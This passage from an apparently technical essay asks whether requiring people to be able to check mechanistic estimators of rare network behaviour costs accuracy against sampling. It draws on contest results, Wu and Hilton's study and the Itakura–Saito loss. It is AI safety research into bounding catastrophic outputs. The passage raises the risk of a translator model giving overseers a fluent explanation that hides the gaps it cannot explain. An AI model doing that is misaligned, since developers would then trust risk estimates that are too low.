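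For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive, and the ranking reversed. *Everything we tried*, by a contestant called 504aldo, describes an estimator based on third-order cumulants that scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. Several teams scored better than 504aldo but had not explained their methods. These scores are from the public leaderboard in September, a month before submissions closed, and the prizes depend on a later run with networks no contestant had seen.

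The same family of methods therefore did worse than sampling on one network but outperformed it 200-fold on a network four times wider and half as deep. Any estimate of how much of the advantage would be lost by requiring checkability has to account for this variation, which occurs even without training.

### Evidence from small language models

The best evidence on trained networks is older and less favourable to mechanistic methods. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token when given random strings of tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with 2³² runs and found that they lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling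 would almost always have returned zero.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the target token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One of these splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are also independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. All four methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

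Importance sampling also produces results that people can check, because anyone with the model can run any input the search finds and see whether it triggers the behaviour. In this case the more checkable method was also more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that checkability always reduces accuracy.

A triggering input shows that the behaviour can occur, but not that it is rare. Suppose each input is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a thousand. A particular input then has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A thousand triggering inputs would prove that the behaviour has a probability of at least 10⁻²⁷, but the true probability could still be one in a hundred. If the search misses an important group of inputs, the full estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of a problem. Developers who want to show that a model is safe need an upper limit on the probability,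 which a list of examples can't provide.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in the less accurate approach partly because it can give a positive estimate when nobody can find a triggering input. Training a model against importance-sampling estimates would also be much like adversarial training, in which developers search for bad cases and train on them.

### When sampling catches up

Nobody has measured how much accuracy an explanation of a trained network would lose by becoming checkable. The calculations below are the author's own and show how different kinds of loss would affect the advantage.

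Suppose that making an explanation checkable adds a fixed bias b to the estimate. Let σ² be the variance of the result from one run of the network. After N runs, sampling has an expected squared error of σ²/N, while the squared error of the biased estimate stays at b² however long the estimator runs. Sampling is therefore more accurate when N is greater than σ²/b².

For a behaviour with probability p, σ² is p(1 − p). The table shows how many runs sampling needs to be as accurate as an estimate that is 10% or 50% too low.

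| True probability | Estimate 10% too low | Estimate 50% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 396 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 4 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹² |

Even a small bias makes a mechanistic estimate of common behaviour pointless, because sampling quickly becomes more accurate. For a behaviour that occurs once in a trillion runs, a mechanistic estimate of half the true probability remains more accurate than sampling for four trillion runs, or about 11 years at a billion runs a day. If checkability introduces only a moderate bias like this, it would hardly affect the uses ARC cares about most.

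The bias matters more when the original lead is modest. If a method needs a hundredth of sampling's operations to reach the same accuracy, its typical error is a tenth of sampling's for the same computation, because sampling's error falls with the square root of the number of runs. If the added bias is as large as the method's typical error, the squared error doubles and the lead drops from 100-fold to 50-fold. A bias three times as large would reduce the lead to 10-fold, and one ten times as large would eliminate it.

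The contest provides some support for this arithmetic. jamesrahenry reports that one contestant combined an analytic estimate with sampling and calculated the best weight to give each. With 64 times the compute budget, the best weight for the analytic estimate was zero. Another contestant had a technique that cut the variance by 44%, but rejected it because it introduced far more bias than that reduction could justify.

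Squared error is a poor guide to rare behaviour, though. Suppose the true probability of a harmful output is 10⁻¹² and the estimate is ten times too high. By the formula, sampling has the lower expected squared error after about 12 billion runs. But that many runs would include a harmful output only about 1% of the time, so sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero. A developer would be safer with the high estimate than with zero, even though zero has the smaller squared error.

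### A dependence left out of the explanation

An explanation can also omit a fact rather than lose a little precision. In the example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose the third condition has a probability of 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁶ when the first two hold. The true probability is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁴. If the checker can't confirm this dependence and the search leaves it out, the estimate stays at 10⁻¹⁸, which is ten thousand times too low.

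Sampling the conditions separately would again not reveal the dependence. Seeing all three conditions together even once would take about 10¹⁴ runs, which is no better than sampling the catastrophe directly.

Wu and Hilton scored their estimators with the Itakura–Saito loss, which suits such errors better than squared error does. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

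The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q and is zero when they are equal. When the estimate ignores the dependence between the conditions, p/q is 10,000, and the loss is 10,000 − 9.2 − 1, or about 9,990. If the conditions are instead independent and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ is ten thousand times too high, p/q is 0.0001, and the loss is 0.0001 + 9.2 − 1, or about 8.2. The underestimate is about 1,200 times worse by this measure, although the squared error is practically the same in both cases.

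The difference arises because the loss grows in proportion to the ratio when the estimate is too low, but only with the ratio's logarithm when the estimate is too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss. Many of Wu and Hilton's estimates were zero, so they had to adjust their estimators' outputs before scoring them.

Because the Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If there is a 1% chance that the explanation has left out a dependence that would raise the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴, the best estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁶. The 1% doubt therefore raises the estimate a hundredfold. If the explanation can't be trusted more than this, a figure like 10⁻¹⁸ is much less precise than it looks.

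This mistake would not change the decision of a developer whose limit for release is 10⁻¹², but a stronger dependence between the conditions could. The true probability would be 10⁻¹², right at the limit, if the third condition always held when the first two did, and 10⁻⁶ if all three always held together.

### If people must read everything

The size of the likely loss depends on what people insist on checking. The strictest rule would require a person to read and confirm the whole description the estimator uses.

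In the random networks of width 256, each layer has 256 averages, 32,896 variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. A person who checked one number a second without stopping would need about four minutes for the averages, nine hours for the variances and covariances, and more than a month for the third-order cumulants.

In practice this person would have to stop at the averages. In Wu and colleagues' theory, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant used. With n = 256, stopping at first order instead of third would therefore multiply the squared error by roughly 256², or 65,000. The real figure also depends on the theory's constants and the network's depth, and a first-order estimate takes much less computation. But more computation wouldn't remove that estimate's error, so sampling would soon become more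 accurate than it as the compute budget grew.

A trained network may have a shorter description than its cumulants, and people can understand a regularity without reading every number it covers. But ARC could not get an adequate estimate from what it understood of a network with only 432 parameters. Under this rule, developers would probably lose nearly all of the advantage for networks of useful size. For rare behaviour, they would probably lose it by leaving out dependences, the error that the Itakura–Saito loss penalizes most.

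### If people read a translation

Developers could instead keep the full explanation for the estimator and have another model write a readable version of it. The estimate would not change, since the estimator never uses the readable version. If writing that version took as much computation as the estimate, it would double the total, so a 100-fold advantage over sampling would fall to 50-fold, and a hundred-billion-fold advantage would still be fifty-billion-fold.

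How much of the advantage is lost depends on what developers do about the parts of an explanation that people can't follow. Suppose a reader of the three-condition explanation can confirm the probabilities of the first two conditions and their independence, but can't follow the argument about the third. A cautious developer would assume that the third condition always holds and estimate the probability as 10⁻¹². If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, this estimate is a million times too high, but its Itakura–Saito loss is only about 12.8. Leaving out the dependence between the conditions gave a loss of 9,990, though that estimate was off by a smaller factor.

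Requiring checkability would therefore do much less damage if the translator marked what it could not explain and the estimate assumed the worst about those parts. But each one-in-a-million condition that the reader can't confirm makes the usable estimate a million times higher, and enough of them would make it too high to be useful, as happened with some proofs about small networks. A translator that left out the difficult parts and still produced a fluent account would be far more dangerous, because the reader would have no reason to raise the estimate.

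Kim and Lee's translator only had to copy a single number, and nobody has tested whether a translator can reliably mark the gaps in an explanation of a network. The reader would also need a way to check whether the marks were complete, which is a smaller version of the original checking problem.

### If people check only the estimator

Under ARC's preferred scheme, people judge only the estimator and the search. Checkability then reduces accuracy only if people refuse to use estimators whose assumptions they don't understand.

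The contest provides a rough measure of this loss, because 504aldo recorded the effect of each change to the estimator at the Phase 2 network size. The last column shows the score of pure sampling divided by the estimator's score. Covariance propagation used less than the minimum share of the budget, so its figure is based on the actual share rather than the minimum.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Lead over sampling |
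|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation, which treats activity as bell-shaped | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 13-fold |
| Third-order cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 54-fold |
| Third-order cumulants with a shortcut for the fourth order | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 108-fold |

Going from covariance propagation to third-order cumulants reduces the squared error about 88-fold. The method comes from ARC's own paper, and people have worked out the mathematics behind it. For the shortcut, 504aldo noticed that one part of the fourth-order statistics is nearly proportional to the covariances, and replaced a compute-heavy calculation with one fitted number per layer. This halved the squared error with about the same amount of computation, but 504aldo regards the reason for the pattern as an open question.

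If people had refused to accept the shortcut, the lead would have been 54-fold instead of 108-fold. They could also have run the full calculation, which is slightly more accurate but would have used at least 95% of the compute budget, compared with 49% for the shortcut. Either way, they would have lost about a factor of two by requiring an estimator they understood. Requiring one as simple as covariance propagation would have reduced the lead about eightfold and left a much larger error that extra computation couldn't remove.

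These ratios are from one contestant's work on random networks. Someone may also discover an explanation for the pattern 504aldo found, in which case even the factor of two would be temporary. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* encourage the search for such explanations by setting aside $30,000 across the two phases for methods that improve understanding. They express less interest in methods that depend on finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

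Checking an estimator is also hard. A language model wrote all of 504aldo's code, under 504aldo's direction. Another contestant tested the fourth-order pattern in a different estimator and found that it almost disappeared in the deeper layers. The two had measured different quantities, and 504aldo's write-up had confused the values before and after the nonlinear step. The estimator still worked, and the public exchange corrected the description before the contest ended. But it took new measurements to establish what the assumption was, even though both contestants knew the subject well and the code was public.

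The fitted numbers came from only eight networks. This was safe in the contest because the new networks came from the same random distribution as those eight. A developer who applied the numbers to a trained network would be assuming that it resembled those eight, and the estimates could be wrong without any warning if training had changed the pattern. For trained networks, people may therefore have to reject more of the shortcuts that work on random ones, and the loss could be well above a factor of two.
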